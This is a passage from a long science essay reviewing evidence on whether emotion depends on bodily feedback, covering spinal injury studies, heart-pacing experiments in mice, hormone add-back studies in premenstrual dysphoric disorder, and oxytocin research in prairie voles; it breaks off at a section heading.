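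George Hohmann, a psychologist who was himself paraplegic, set out to test this. For *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings* (1966), he interviewed 25 American veterans who had lived with spinal injuries for 2 to 17 years. The injuries were at five levels from the neck to the base of the spine, with five men at each level. He asked each man to recall a notable emotional experience from before the injury and a comparable one from after it, and to say how the feelings differed.

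| Feeling | Weaker | Unchanged | Stronger | Could not compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual excitement | 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear | 18 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Anger | 20 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Grief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Sentimentality | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 |
| Emotion overall | 21 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The men with injuries at the neck and upper chest reported the largest losses. One of them dropped a lit cigarette in bed where he could hardly reach it, and was surprised that he did not feel afraid. He described his anger as "thinking mad, not shaking mad". Another still shouted and swore at injustice, partly to stop people taking advantage of him, but called it "a mental kind of anger". Hohmann compared this man to Sherrington's dogs and suggested that the dogs, too, had only been acting.

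Almost all the men became more sentimental, which does not fit a general dulling of emotion. They cried or felt a lump in the throat more easily at films, church services and farewells. Hohmann wondered whether they were mildly depressed or had become more aware of tender feelings. The men could still feel tears and a tight throat, which occur above the injury, so this result is weaker evidence against James's theory than it would otherwise be. All three men whose fear increased had injuries at the base of the spine and described incidents of falling. Two walked with crutches and the third with an artificial leg.

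Hohmann knew that his results depended on memories, some more than a decade old. He also believed before he started that high injuries reduce emotion, and he conducted and scored every interview himself. The men had grown older too, and several thought they had simply become more mature. Hohmann answered part of this criticism in advance. An earlier interviewer, McKelligott, had found few changes in some of the same men, but they told Hohmann that they had misled McKelligott to avoid seeming odd. They trusted Hohmann because he was "one of us", which could have made them more honest or more willing to agree with him.

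### A replication with the opposite result

In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings*, a Dutch team (Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues, 1991) tried to repeat the study without these weaknesses. They studied 37 patients, using trained interviewers whom they had told to treat both theories as equally plausible. The patients chose two experiences, one from before the injury and one from after, that were similar in what had happened and how much it had mattered to them. They then marked which statements on a list applied to each experience. Some statements described bodily sensations, such as shaky hands, and others described thoughts and urges, such as wanting comfort or having no control.

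Twenty-three patients could recall comparable episodes of fear from before and after their injury. Their average score for thoughts and urges rose from 10.8 to 13.1, while their average score for bodily sensations stayed at 7.6. Among the 32 who compared episodes of anger, both scores rose slightly, by amounts that could be due to chance. All 37 patients also rated how the strength, speed, duration and frequency of five emotions had changed since the injury. On 18 of the 20 scales, the average answer pointed to more emotion. The 14 patients with neck injuries gave similar answers.

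Two things may explain how patients kept their bodily sensations after losing so many nerves. Bermond and colleagues found that some patients felt emotion in parts of the body where they should have had no sensation, much as amputees feel a missing limb. Reflexes that the brain no longer controls may also cause stronger sensations in the parts that can still feel. Patients with higher injuries did report fewer bodily signs of fear, as Hohmann would have expected, but they did not report fewer thoughts and urges.

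This study also had weaknesses. The interviewers always asked about the recent experience in the morning and the older one after lunch, in a programme that exhausted some patients. Fatigue and fading memories could both have lowered the scores for the time before the injury, making emotion seem to have increased. When the researchers explained at the end that most theories give bodily signals an important role, about a fifth of the patients changed their minds about whether their emotions had changed, which casts doubt on both studies.

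Part of the disagreement may be about words. Bermond and colleagues read "thinking mad, not shaking mad" as full anger without the trembling, while Hohmann read it as a weaker feeling. Both readings could be accurate descriptions of the same man. Whether he was less angry depends on whether heat and trembling are part of anger or only accompany it, and researchers cannot settle that by counting statements on a questionnaire.

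### Later tests of people with spinal injuries

Later researchers relied less on memory and compared patients with other people. *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury* (Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues, 2006) lists several such studies that found no impairment, including those by Chwalisz and colleagues (1988) and Cobos and colleagues (2002). Cobos and colleagues used emotional pictures and recorded bodily reactions as well as reported feelings. The study by Chwalisz and colleagues counts only partly against James. It also supports the idea that people feel some emotions more intensely when they perceive more of their body's response, and a bodily signal can add to a feeling in this way without being necessary for it.

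Other results favour James more. In 1994 Montoya and Schandry found that people with complete injuries at the neck or upper chest were worse than healthy people at detecting their own heartbeats and reported less intense emotions. Participants who detected their heartbeats better tended to report stronger emotions. In 2015 Pistoia and colleagues showed pictures of emotional faces and scenes to patients with complete injuries. The patients recognised the expressions normally but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to frightening and angry scenes. Recognising fear in somebody else's face is therefore a poor test of whether a person can feel it.

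Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016), in *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing*, a commentary on the study by Pistoia and colleagues, point out that a spinal injury could alter emotion even if bodily signals did not matter, because many patients have depression, anxiety or chronic pain and all of them have to adjust to a serious loss. They suggest adding a comparison group of people with intact spinal cords who have had another serious loss, such as the removal of a breast or prostate. They also recommend recording the body's responses during the test, because injuries that look alike can leave different nerves working.

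Nicotra and colleagues recorded bodily responses and brain activity in seven patients with spinal cord injuries and seven healthy people as angry faces appeared on a screen. Half the times one of the faces appeared, it came with a painful shock to the upper arm, where all the patients could feel it. Both groups learned which face predicted the shock. When that face appeared without a shock, the healthy people's hearts slowed and the blood vessels in their fingers tightened, but the patients as a group showed no such response. The patients also had more activity than the healthy group in some brain regions involved in pain and threat, and less in others that help to regulate emotion. A person can therefore learn that something is dangerous without the usual bodily reaction, although the brain may process the danger differently. The experiment did not measure how afraid anyone felt, and seven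 patients with injuries of differing severity are too few for a firm conclusion.

The level of the injury may explain more of the conflict. Pecchinenda, Gonzalez Pizzio and colleagues (2022) argue in *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* that researchers should separate people with complete injuries at or above the sixth thoracic segment, roughly the middle of the chest, from everyone else. Damage there disrupts the brain's control of most of the sympathetic system. Lower injuries may leave much of it working, so a study that mixes the two groups could miss a real effect. Injury level cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the patients with neck injuries in the Dutch study did not report weaker emotions either.

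### Signals that survive the damage

The brain still receives signals from the body after a complete spinal cord injury at the neck. The vagus nerve leaves the brain through the base of the skull and runs down the neck outside the spinal cord, so it can still carry signals from the heart, lungs and gut. The nerves of the face also bypass the cord. Blood still carries hormones to the brain, including cortisol, whose release does not depend on the cord. Adrenaline release does depend on it, because the nerves that trigger it leave the cord below the injury, in the chest and upper back. After a high injury, the brain has largely lost the ability to trigger a surge of adrenaline, but irritation below the injury can still set off a sudden sympathetic reaction, with high blood pressure and a feeling of anxiety.

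| Case | Mainly lost | Still available |
|---|---|---|
| Sherrington's dogs | Nerve signals between the brain and the organs of the chest and abdomen | Head and shoulders, hormones in the blood |
| Cannon's cats | Sympathetic responses, release of adrenaline | Vagus, muscles, face, other hormones |
| People with a complete high spinal injury | Sensation below the injury, most of the brain's sympathetic control | Vagus, face, cortisol |
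| People with pure autonomic failure | Automatic responses of the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands | Muscles, face, sensation from the skin |

The patients in these cases each lack only some signals from the body, unlike the patient James imagined, who could feel nothing inside or out. If an emotion survives this loss, it did not depend on the missing signal, but it may still have depended on another.

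Facial feedback could in principle sustain emotion after a spinal injury, but facial movement does not seem necessary for emotion, at least in people whose other bodily signals are intact. *Applying Evolutionary Thinking to the Study of Emotion*, a review of theories of emotion, describes people with Möbius syndrome, which paralyses the face from birth, who experience emotions and recognise facial expressions normally. James's supporters have long argued that smiling or frowning affects how people feel, but the review notes that many attempts to replicate this effect have failed.

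### Pure autonomic failure

The autonomic nerves, which include the sympathetic nerves, control the heart, blood vessels, gut and glands without deliberate effort. In pure autonomic failure, a rare disease that begins in middle age or later, these nerves degenerate, and a fright no longer makes the patient's heart race or palms sweat. The disease is a cleaner test than spinal injury because it does not cause paralysis or a general loss of sensation.

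Heims, Critchley and colleagues gave such patients a set of psychological tests in *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004). The patients did as well as healthy people at recognising emotional expressions, working out what others were thinking and judging social situations. They also did as well on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people learn from wins and losses to avoid decks of cards that lose them money in the long run. They scored lower on only one test, which asked them to attribute emotions and may depend more on subjective feeling. The difference was not specific to any one emotion, and the researchers said it needed confirmation.

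An earlier brain-imaging study by Critchley, Mathias and Dolan, *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states* (2001), found slightly reduced emotional responses in people with the same disease, along with unusual activity in brain regions that monitor the body. The two studies suggest that automatic bodily responses contribute something to feeling, but that adults can understand emotion and make good decisions without them. These patients had normal bodily responses for decades before they became ill, so a child who had never had them might fare differently.

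### Pacing the hearts of mice

All these cases involve taking bodily signals away. Until recently, nobody could add a single signal without causing other effects. Adrenaline affects the whole body, and electrical stimulation of the vagus nerve slows the heart and breathing and can itself reduce anxiety. In *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023) solved much of this problem by controlling the hearts of mice with light.

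The researchers injected the mice with a harmless virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, and designed it so that only heart muscle cells would make the protein. Each mouse later wore a small vest with an LED over its chest. Flashes of amber light passed through the skin and made the heart contract. The researchers paced the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second in every two seconds. A mouse's heart can normally reach 660 beats a minute. Control mice wore the same vest and received the same light, but their hearts lacked the protein.

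The fast rhythm did not seem unpleasant in itself. When the light came on in only one half of a box, the mice spent as much time there as in the other half. Pacing did not slow their walking or change their response to a hot plate. But in a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, paced mice spent less time in the exposed arms than control mice. They also avoided the middle of an open arena, where a mouse is more vulnerable to predators.

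A third test used thirsty mice that had learned to press a lever for water. When there were no shocks, eight paced mice pressed as often as eight controls. The next day, one press in ten gave a mild shock instead of water. The control mice carried on almost as before, but the paced mice slowed down and waited longer after each shock, and three of them did not finish the session. Control mice became this cautious only when the researchers raised the risk of a shock to three in ten.

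The heart rate itself seems to have mattered, since irregular artificial pacing at around 660 beats a minute had no effect on anxiety. But the pacing differed from a natural fright, in which the heart speeds up along with many other changes in the body. It made the lower chambers of the heart beat abnormally and could briefly lower blood pressure. Hsueh and colleagues think this fall in pressure is unlikely to explain the anxiety, because drugs that lower blood pressure usually reduce anxiety or leave it unchanged. *Cardiac optogenetics*, a commentary by Rodriguez-Rozada, Frantz and Tovote (2023), describes the method as a "rather coarse manipulation" and calls for more precise ways to control the heart.

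Pacing increased activity in several brain regions, including the posterior insula, a part of the cortex that receives signals from inside the body. The researchers then gave more mice a second light-sensitive protein, which silences nerve cells, in the posterior insula and paced their hearts during the lever task. All six mice with a silenced insula completed the session despite the shocks, compared with one of six whose insula remained active. The mice with a silenced insula also spent more time in the exposed arms of the maze, but they still pressed the lever more slowly than when there was no risk. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, did not reduce the effect of pacing on either test.

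Silencing the insula in mice with unpaced hearts did not make them bolder, so the treatment was not simply calming them. The insula appears to have been necessary for the racing heart to affect behaviour, but not for ordinary caution. This is causal evidence for part of what James believed, since a change in the heart altered the animals' behaviour towards danger. It is also evidence that a racing heart is not enough for fear, because the same rhythm had no noticeable effect in a safe place, although how the mice felt is unknown.

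### Breathing and the length of a freeze

A frightened mouse often freezes, and its breathing then settles into a deep, regular rhythm of about four breaths a second. *Breathing-driven prefrontal oscillations regulate maintenance of conditioned-fear evoked freezing independently of initiation* (Bagur, Lefort and colleagues, 2021) traces how this rhythm affects the brain. Each breath moves air through the nose and activates the olfactory bulb, which processes smells. The bulb passes the rhythm to part of the prefrontal cortex. While the mice were frozen, 45 per cent of the cells recorded there fired in time with the rhythm, compared with 23 per cent while the mice were active.

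The team taught mice to expect a shock after a tone, and tested them with the tone the next day. Mice without olfactory bulbs froze less than mice that had undergone a sham operation. Removing the bulbs can change behaviour in other ways, so the team also tested mice with intact bulbs, using light to disrupt the rhythm only during the test. These mice froze less too. In both experiments the mice started to freeze about as readily as usual, but each bout was shorter. Bouts longer than 30 seconds disappeared when the light was on.

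An earlier study had found the opposite: mice froze more after a drug damaged the lining of their noses. Bagur and colleagues saw a similar tendency with the same drug, but the drug also made the mice lose weight, lowered their body temperature and suppressed part of their sleep. The surgery and light experiments are therefore better evidence, though both altered the brain's response to breathing, not breathing itself. The light could also have disturbed other activity in the olfactory bulb.

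If the result is right, feedback from the body can keep a fearful reaction going without having started it. That would answer Cannon's objection about speed, but it would mean giving up James's claim that the bodily change comes first. People with spinal injuries show faint signs of something similar. Several of the men with injuries in the lower back told Hohmann that their fear was as strong as before but ended sooner. One said that after a near miss in his car, he now calmed down as soon as he knew he was safe, whereas it used to take him two or three hours. In the Dutch study, the duration of fear was one of only two scales on which the average answer pointed to a decrease, but the decrease was small enough to be due to chance.

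### Interoceptive inference

The theory of interoceptive inference offers one explanation for why the same heartbeat has different effects in different places, and why emotion can survive when signals from the body are missing. It builds on the idea that the brain constantly predicts sensations, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive, and revises its picture of the world to reduce the mismatch. In 2013 the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Hugo Critchley applied this idea to emotion. In their theory, a feeling depends on the brain's best explanation of what is happening inside the body and why.

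A simplified version of the calculation is:

*estimate = prediction + w × (signal − prediction)*

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how reliable the brain considers the signal relative to its own prediction. If the brain predicts a heart rate of 70 beats a minute, the signals indicate 110 and *w* is 0.5, the estimate is 90. The brain must also find a cause for the heart rate. On a steep hill, the climb explains a pounding heart, but in an exposed place the brain may treat the same heartbeat as evidence of danger. The brain can also reduce the mismatch by changing the body to match its prediction, as when the heart speeds up before a race.

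If an injury removes the signal, *w* falls to zero and only the prediction is left. Someone who has often felt their heart pound in a dangerous place may still expect it to pound there, and may still feel afraid. This account fits people who became ill or injured as adults. It also allows for weaker feelings, since the prediction may fade if no signal ever confirms it.

The same flexibility is a weakness, because prediction can explain why emotion survives an injury and the missing signal can explain why it weakens. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure how much weight a person gives to bodily signals before they test the emotion. Attention is supposed to increase that weight. *Sensing and feeling* (an overview of recent research) describes a study in which people answered text messages ten times a day about what they were noticing and how they felt. They were noticing sensations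 inside the body about a fifth of the time, and they felt worse and more tired when they paid more attention to those sensations. Attention to sounds had no such link to how they felt. But people who feel ill or tired also have more reason to notice their bodies, so the study doesn't show which came first.

The results from mice with paced hearts fit interoceptive inference well, but they also fit simpler theories. A racing heart might add to the caution a risky place has already produced, with no prediction involved. A better test would compare an expected change in heart rate with an unexpected one of the same size. If both had the same effect on emotion, even in people who relied heavily on bodily signals, that would be strong evidence against interoceptive inference.

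### Damasio's "as-if" loop

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed another way emotion could survive the loss of bodily signals. In his somatic marker hypothesis, the prospect of a gain or loss produces a bodily change, and the brain uses the resulting sensation to help choose what to do. The critical review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* quotes his example of a squirrel that saw a cat, "was jolted by the body state, and ran". According to the review, this differs from James's theory because it gives bodily sensations a role in decisions as well as feelings.

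People with pure autonomic failure did well on the Iowa Gambling Task, although they should have had trouble if such decisions depend on signals from the body. Damasio argues that the brain does not always need those signals. After enough experience, brain regions that respond to an emotional event can directly activate the regions that map the body, producing the pattern that a racing heart or a tight stomach would have caused. He called this an "as-if body loop", because the brain responds as if the body had changed. Heims, Critchley and colleagues suggested that such a process might protect people who lose their autonomic responses late in life.

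Given the as-if loop, a person might need a working body to acquire emotions, and might always need the brain's map of that body, but could still feel afraid even if their heart didn't respond. A hormone that acts by making the heart race would then be one of several causes of fear. Disembodied feelings would be possible for someone who once had a body with normal responses, and perhaps for anything else with a suitable map.

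The two theories overlap, since a simulation of the body can serve as a prediction about it. They differ over cases where real signals contradict the brain's expectations. According to interoceptive inference, the mismatch itself affects the feeling. The as-if loop was meant mainly to explain how the brain can manage without a real bodily change, and it does not predict this effect.

Damasio's proposal risks protecting almost any body-based theory from refutation, because whenever emotion survives the loss of a signal, a defender can say that the brain simulated the signal. The proposal does make predictions that could fail. Strong emotion after such a loss should come with activity in the brain regions that map the body, and silencing those regions should weaken the emotion. People who have lacked a signal since birth should also have nothing to simulate. People with Möbius syndrome have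 never felt their faces smile or frown normally, yet they have normal emotions, which counts against a learned simulation of the face. But they did grow up with hearts that raced and stomachs that tightened, so a harder test would be a person who had never received those signals either.

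## Premenstrual dysphoric disorder: the same hormones with different effects on mood

A hormone can affect how a person feels without making the heart pound. The ovaries' steroid hormones, oestradiol (the main form of oestrogen) and progesterone, pass easily from the blood into the brain and act on nerve cells there. Many people blame them for bad moods before a period. In premenstrual dysphoric disorder (PMDD), these moods are severe enough that psychiatrists classify them as an illness. Researchers have removed the hormones from women with PMDD and then restored them, much as Berthold removed and replaced his roosters' testes, but the women can describe how they feel.

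### A mood that follows the menstrual cycle

The ovaries produce most of their progesterone in the luteal phase, the roughly two weeks between ovulation and menstruation. During this phase, and especially in its last week, women with PMDD become irritable, sad, anxious or prone to mood swings. They recover within a few days of the start of their period. *Role of allopregnanolone-mediated γ-aminobutyric acid A receptor sensitivity* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) puts the share of women with PMDD at 3 to 8 per cent. A diagnosis requires at least five symptoms, including a core mood symptom, in most cycles over a year, and the symptoms must interfere with work or social life. Nearly a fifth of patients have had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

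PMDD looks like the clearest case of a mood caused by hormones. The symptoms follow the ovarian cycle, and in most patients they stop if a surgeon removes the ovaries. Yet women with the disorder have much the same levels of oestradiol and progesterone as other women. *Differential sensitivity* (Rubinow and Schmidt, 2025) traces the idea that such illnesses come from too much or too little of a hormone to 1889, when the physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard claimed that injecting himself with extracts of animal testicles had miraculous effects. Doctors went on to try ground-up organs for all sorts of diseases. Thyroid gland did help people with thyroid deficiency, and adrenal gland helped people with Addison's disease, but researchers who looked for a missing hormone in PMDD had little success.

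### Removing the hormones and returning them

Normal hormone levels could mean that the hormones have nothing to do with PMDD, or that some women react differently to the same hormones. Schmidt, Nieman and colleagues (1998) tested these explanations at the US National Institute of Mental Health in *Differential behavioral effects of gonadal steroids in women*. They used leuprolide, a drug that imitates the hormone the hypothalamus uses to control the pituitary and, indirectly, the ovaries. Leuprolide stimulates the ovaries at first, but with continued treatment the pituitary stops responding and the ovaries almost stop making oestradiol and progesterone. A doctor can then add back one hormone at a time.

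Twenty women with premenstrual syndrome, the older and broader term the researchers used, received either leuprolide or a placebo, ten in each group. Six of the ten on leuprolide improved, and none on the placebo did. Four of eight other women who knew they were taking leuprolide also improved. The ten women who improved stayed on leuprolide and received oestradiol for four weeks and progesterone for another four, in doses that produced ordinary blood levels, without knowing which hormone they were taking. Fifteen women without the syndrome followed a similar programme, and five women with it received placebo hormones while continuing leuprolide.

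Sadness, anxiety and irritability returned in the women with the syndrome when they took either hormone. Mood did not change in the 15 women without the syndrome or in the five on placebo hormones. Schmidt and colleagues could therefore rule out two explanations: that the hormones depress everyone who takes them, and that going through the treatment is enough to bring the symptoms back.

This result is better controlled than anything in the early adrenaline studies, but it applies only to women who had first improved on leuprolide. Eight of the 18 women who took the drug did not improve, so something other than the hormones their ovaries were then producing was probably sustaining their symptoms. In *PMS*, a commentary on the experiment, Speroff (1998) says that such treatment generally works in 60 to 70 per cent of patients.

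### The larger replication

Wei, Wakim and colleagues repeated the experiment with many more participants in *Differential Effects of Ovarian Steroids in Women* (*American Journal of Psychiatry*, 2025). Schmidt and two other members of the 1998 team were also on the new team, so the replication was not independent. According to *Response to Hormonal Suppression, Hormonal Add-Back Distinguishes Women With PMDD* in *Psychiatric News*, 34 women with PMDD who improved on leuprolide entered the hormone phase, along with 76 women without the disorder. Each woman received five weeks of oestradiol and five weeks of progesterone in random order, with a two-week break between them.

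At least one mood symptom returned under both hormones in 13 of the 34 women (38 per cent), only under progesterone in seven (21 per cent) and only under oestradiol in four (12 per cent). In total, symptoms returned in 20 women under progesterone and 17 under oestradiol, and ten women did not relapse under either. The 76 comparison women reported no difference in symptoms under either hormone.

Reports differ on how many women with PMDD began the study. Psychiatric News gives 41, and NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, gives 49. The 34 who improved would be 83 per cent of 41 or 69 per cent of 49. The second percentage is closer to the success rate that Speroff gives. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the two groups in the hormone phase.

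The physical symptoms followed a different pattern from the moods. In the women with PMDD, bloating and food cravings remained raised whether or not they were taking a hormone. This makes it unlikely that the women felt low simply because they felt bloated, which is how a follower of William James might have explained their mood. Other bodily sensations could still have contributed.

An earlier brain-imaging study with the same hormone treatment, *Subgenual cingulate resting regional cerebral blood flow in premenstrual dysphoric disorder* (Wei, Baller and colleagues, 2021), compared 20 women with PMDD and 43 without it. The table shows how closely the two groups' average blood hormone levels matched on the days of the scans. It also gives a clinician's rating of premenstrual symptoms on a 36-point scale.

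| Treatment | Group | Oestradiol (pg/ml) | Progesterone (ng/ml) | Symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuprolide alone | PMDD | 10.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Leuprolide alone | Comparison | 11.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| With progesterone | PMDD | 7.7 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| With progesterone | Comparison | 9.4 | 13.3 | 1.1 |
| With oestradiol | PMDD | 145.5 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| With oestradiol | Comparison | 123.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

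The groups did not differ significantly in hormone levels, but they did differ significantly in symptoms under either hormone. An average score of 6 or 7 is not high, since the researchers counted anything below 5 as remission. Scores varied widely, so some women probably relapsed badly and others hardly at all.

Under both hormones, resting blood flow also fell in the subgenual cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain that helps regulate mood, but only in the women with PMDD. This drop could be part of the cause of their low mood or a result of it.

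### A change in hormone level

The women in the 1998 experiment felt worst one or two weeks after starting a hormone, then began to feel better while still taking it. The rise in the hormone may therefore have mattered more than the level it reached. Schmidt's group tested this idea in *Premenstrual Dysphoric Disorder Symptoms Following Ovarian Suppression* (2017) by giving women with PMDD oestradiol and progesterone together, at a steady dose, for three months.

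If the brain has its own monthly rhythm, which produces symptoms whenever hormone levels are above some threshold, the women should have had a bad spell in each of the three months. If the rise in hormones triggers the symptoms, they should have had one bad spell at the beginning and then recovered.

Twenty women took leuprolide and 14 improved. The analysis covered 12 of these, because blood tests showed that the other two had not taken the hormones as instructed. The women first had a month of placebo patches and suppositories, which made no significant difference. In the first month on the real hormones, their own symptom ratings were 3.8 points higher than on leuprolide alone, and the clinicians' ratings were 4.6 points higher. In the second and third months, both ratings returned to about what they had been before the hormones, although hormone levels in the blood stayed high.

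The same woman could therefore have similar hormone levels but very different moods in two different months, so a doctor could not have worked out how she felt from her hormone levels alone.

The study was small, and only seven of the 12 women relapsed. The clinicians knew when the real hormones began, and ten of the women had some bleeding on the hormones but none on the placebo, so they could have guessed which they were taking. Neither problem easily explains why the women's own symptom ratings fell again while the treatment continued. Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that a bad spell in PMDD ends after a few weeks regardless of hormone levels. A group whose hormones rose, fell and rose again would have made a stronger test, because a second rise should have brought on a second bad spell.

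Falling hormone levels may matter too. Two women's symptoms returned in the third month, around the time their progesterone dropped. In *Effects of gonadal steroids in women with a history of postpartum depression*, Bloch, Schmidt and colleagues (2000) found something similar when they gave women oestrogen and progesterone and then withdrew the hormones. Depressive symptoms increased in women who had once been depressed after giving birth, while women without that history were not significantly affected.

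### Allopregnanolone and GABA-A receptors

The leading explanation for PMDD concerns allopregnanolone, a steroid that acts on nerve cells. Enzymes in the ovaries, adrenal glands and brain make it from progesterone. This conversion is well established. In *The steroid metabolome in women with premenstrual dysphoric disorder*, Nguyen, Reuter and colleagues (2017) gave progesterone to 15 women with PMDD and 15 without it. Allopregnanolone rose in the blood of both groups.

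The evidence for the next step is almost as strong. Allopregnanolone acts on the GABA-A receptor, which is a channel in the cell membrane. When the neurotransmitter GABA opens this channel, chloride ions enter the cell, which usually makes it less likely to fire. Allopregnanolone strengthens GABA's effect by making the channel open more often or for longer. In people, it causes drowsiness and slows quick eye movements, and both effects increase with the dose.

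A substance with these effects ought to calm people, so it is puzzling that it would make anyone irritable or anxious. Women with PMDD may produce an abnormal amount of it, but the studies reviewed by Gao and colleagues, which measured allopregnanolone over the natural cycle, had conflicting results. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment is more informative, because every woman took the same dose of progesterone and the researchers had already confirmed that the patients were sensitive to hormones. Allopregnanolone rose by almost the same amount in both groups. However, the researchers measured it in the blood, and levels in the brain could have differed.

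The other suggestion is that the receptors respond abnormally. A GABA-A receptor consists of five protein subunits, drawn from 19 kinds, and the combination affects how strongly it responds to allopregnanolone. In rodents, the combination changes as hormone levels change. In *Kamishoyosan reduces anxiety-like behavior by modulating GABAA receptor subunit expression*, Harada-Nitta, Ogura and colleagues (2026) gave rats progesterone and then withdrew it. The rats behaved more anxiously in a raised maze, and the genes for two subunits, α4 and δ, were more active in part of the hippocampus. According to *Transcription of GABAA receptor subunits in circulating monocytes*, a study of women with PMDD, sudden exposure to allopregnanolone can also increase receptors with these subunits. In some rodent experiments, the receptors returned to normal once hormone levels were stable, which fits the bad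 spell that faded after a month.

The evidence from rodents is suggestive, but a rat's caution in a maze is a poor model of the hopelessness a woman may feel for a week each month. Researchers also cannot easily examine receptors in living patients' brains, and the activity of receptor genes in blood cells may not match what happens in the brain. Abnormal receptors are therefore the least certain part of the explanation, although they are supposed to distinguish women with PMDD from everyone else.

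The best evidence in patients that allopregnanolone matters comes from a small trial of dutasteride, a drug that blocks an enzyme needed to make it. A high dose prevented the usual rise in allopregnanolone during the luteal phase and eased the symptoms. The drug also blocks the conversion of other steroids, including testosterone, so the benefit might not have come from allopregnanolone alone. Dutasteride also prevents the fall that normally follows the rise, so the trial doesn't show which of the two triggers symptoms. Gao and colleagues think the rapid fall triggers PMDD, but in the three-month experiment the symptoms appeared after the hormones had gone up.

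Oestradiol is a bigger problem for the theory because the body does not turn it into allopregnanolone. In the large replication, oestradiol brought symptoms back in half of the women, even though they were taking it with leuprolide and had almost no progesterone in their blood. Allopregnanolone may explain much of what progesterone does in PMDD, but it cannot easily explain why oestradiol has a similar effect.

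### Why the same hormone affects one woman and not another

Rubinow and Schmidt call PMDD "a hormone-regulated disorder rather than a hormone disorder". They compare it with photosensitive epilepsy, in which flashing lights that are harmless to most people cause seizures. Progesterone can likewise cause one woman's low mood even though it has no noticeable effect on another's, because their brains respond to it differently.

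Changing how the brain responds should then help even if the ovaries function as before. The usual first treatment for PMDD is an antidepressant that acts on serotonin and does not shut down the ovaries. Gao and colleagues report that 60 to 90 per cent of patients respond to these drugs, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for a placebo.

Some of the difference between women may lie within individual cells. Schmidt's group grew white blood cells from women with and without PMDD and exposed the cells to oestradiol or progesterone. A set of genes that helps to control other genes responded differently in the two groups. Because the cells were exposed to the hormones outside the body, the women's beliefs at the time about where they were in their cycle cannot explain this result. But white blood cells do not produce moods, and the researchers have not shown that these genes cause the disorder.

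Early exposure to hormones may help make a brain sensitive to them later. In 1959 Charles Phoenix and colleagues exposed female guinea pigs to testosterone before birth. When these animals received testosterone again as adults, they became aggressive and showed male mating behaviour, unlike females without the early exposure. Nobody knows whether early hormones have a similar effect in PMDD. If they do, a woman's current hormones could trigger a mood only because earlier hormones had made her brain sensitive to them.

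Rubinow and Schmidt also argue that PMDD is a distinct state into which the brain switches, as in a seizure, rather than a stronger version of a response that everyone has. Sensitivity to heat is a response that varies in strength. A person who finds 21 degrees too hot is more sensitive than someone who is comfortable, but enough heat will bother them both. The way PMDD symptoms can vanish suddenly when a period begins gives some support to the idea of a switch. The add-back experiments give weaker support, because the women in the comparison groups received only ordinary doses, and a larger or faster rise might have affected some of them too. The researchers also chose comparison women with no premenstrual mood symptoms. This left out the many women who have mild ones, so the contrast may look sharper than it is in the population.

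The evidence from PMDD also concerns moods, which last longer than a fright or a burst of anger and are less tied to a particular event. The women rated how irritable, sad or anxious they had been over the day, so their ratings do not show whether progesterone changes how a person reacts to a snake, an insult or good news. PMDD depends on ovarian hormones in the women who have it, but that does not imply that everyone's sadness or irritability depends on them.

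The comparison women spent about three months with very little oestradiol or progesterone in their blood, and in the replication their mood symptoms were low both then and after the hormones returned. Their everyday moods evidently did not need the ovaries' normal monthly supply of these hormones. But they still had cortisol and thyroid hormone, and their brains may have made some steroids of their own, as the brains of song sparrows do.

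## Voles and mice without peptide receptors: attachment and lasting aggression

The women who took leuprolide still had receptors for oestradiol and progesterone, so any steroids their brains made could still have acted. In animals, biologists can rule this out by editing the gene for a receptor so that a hormone can't act through it, wherever the hormone comes from. In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers removed the oxytocin receptor from prairie voles, rodents that form lasting bonds with their mates.

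### Drug studies of the pair bond

Only about 4 to 9 per cent of mammal species are socially monogamous, according to *Rethinking the Architecture of Attachment* (Berendzen and Manoli, 2022). Prairie voles that have lived and mated together huddle side by side, raise their pups together and drive away strangers of the opposite sex. Partners show signs of anxiety and stress when researchers separate them. A pair bond lasts too long to count as a single emotion, but it affects when a vole is affectionate, aggressive or distressed.

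In the laboratory, researchers usually measure a vole's attachment with the partner-preference test. They tether its partner at one end of an enclosure and an unfamiliar vole of the opposite sex at the other, then let the vole move freely between them for three hours. A bonded vole huddles mostly with its partner.

In the 1990s and early 2000s, several kinds of evidence made oxytocin look essential to this preference. Voles given oxytocin in the brain could bond without mating, and drugs that block the oxytocin receptor disrupted bonding in voles that had lived together. Prairie voles also have more oxytocin receptors than promiscuous vole species in certain brain regions, including the nucleus accumbens, which helps animals learn what is rewarding. Researchers strengthened or weakened bonding by using viruses to raise or lower the number of receptors in particular regions.

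Johnson, Zweig and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding*, note a debate about whether oxytocin promotes bonding in males through its own receptor at all. The Scientist's *Monogamous Rodents Don't Need "Love Molecule" To Pair Up* therefore simplifies a little when it describes this literature as settled, with every disruption of the receptor in adults preventing a bond. Oxytocin and vasopressin share seven of their nine amino acids, and each can bind to the other's receptors, so a drug meant for one receptor may act on another.

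### Bonding and parenting without the receptor

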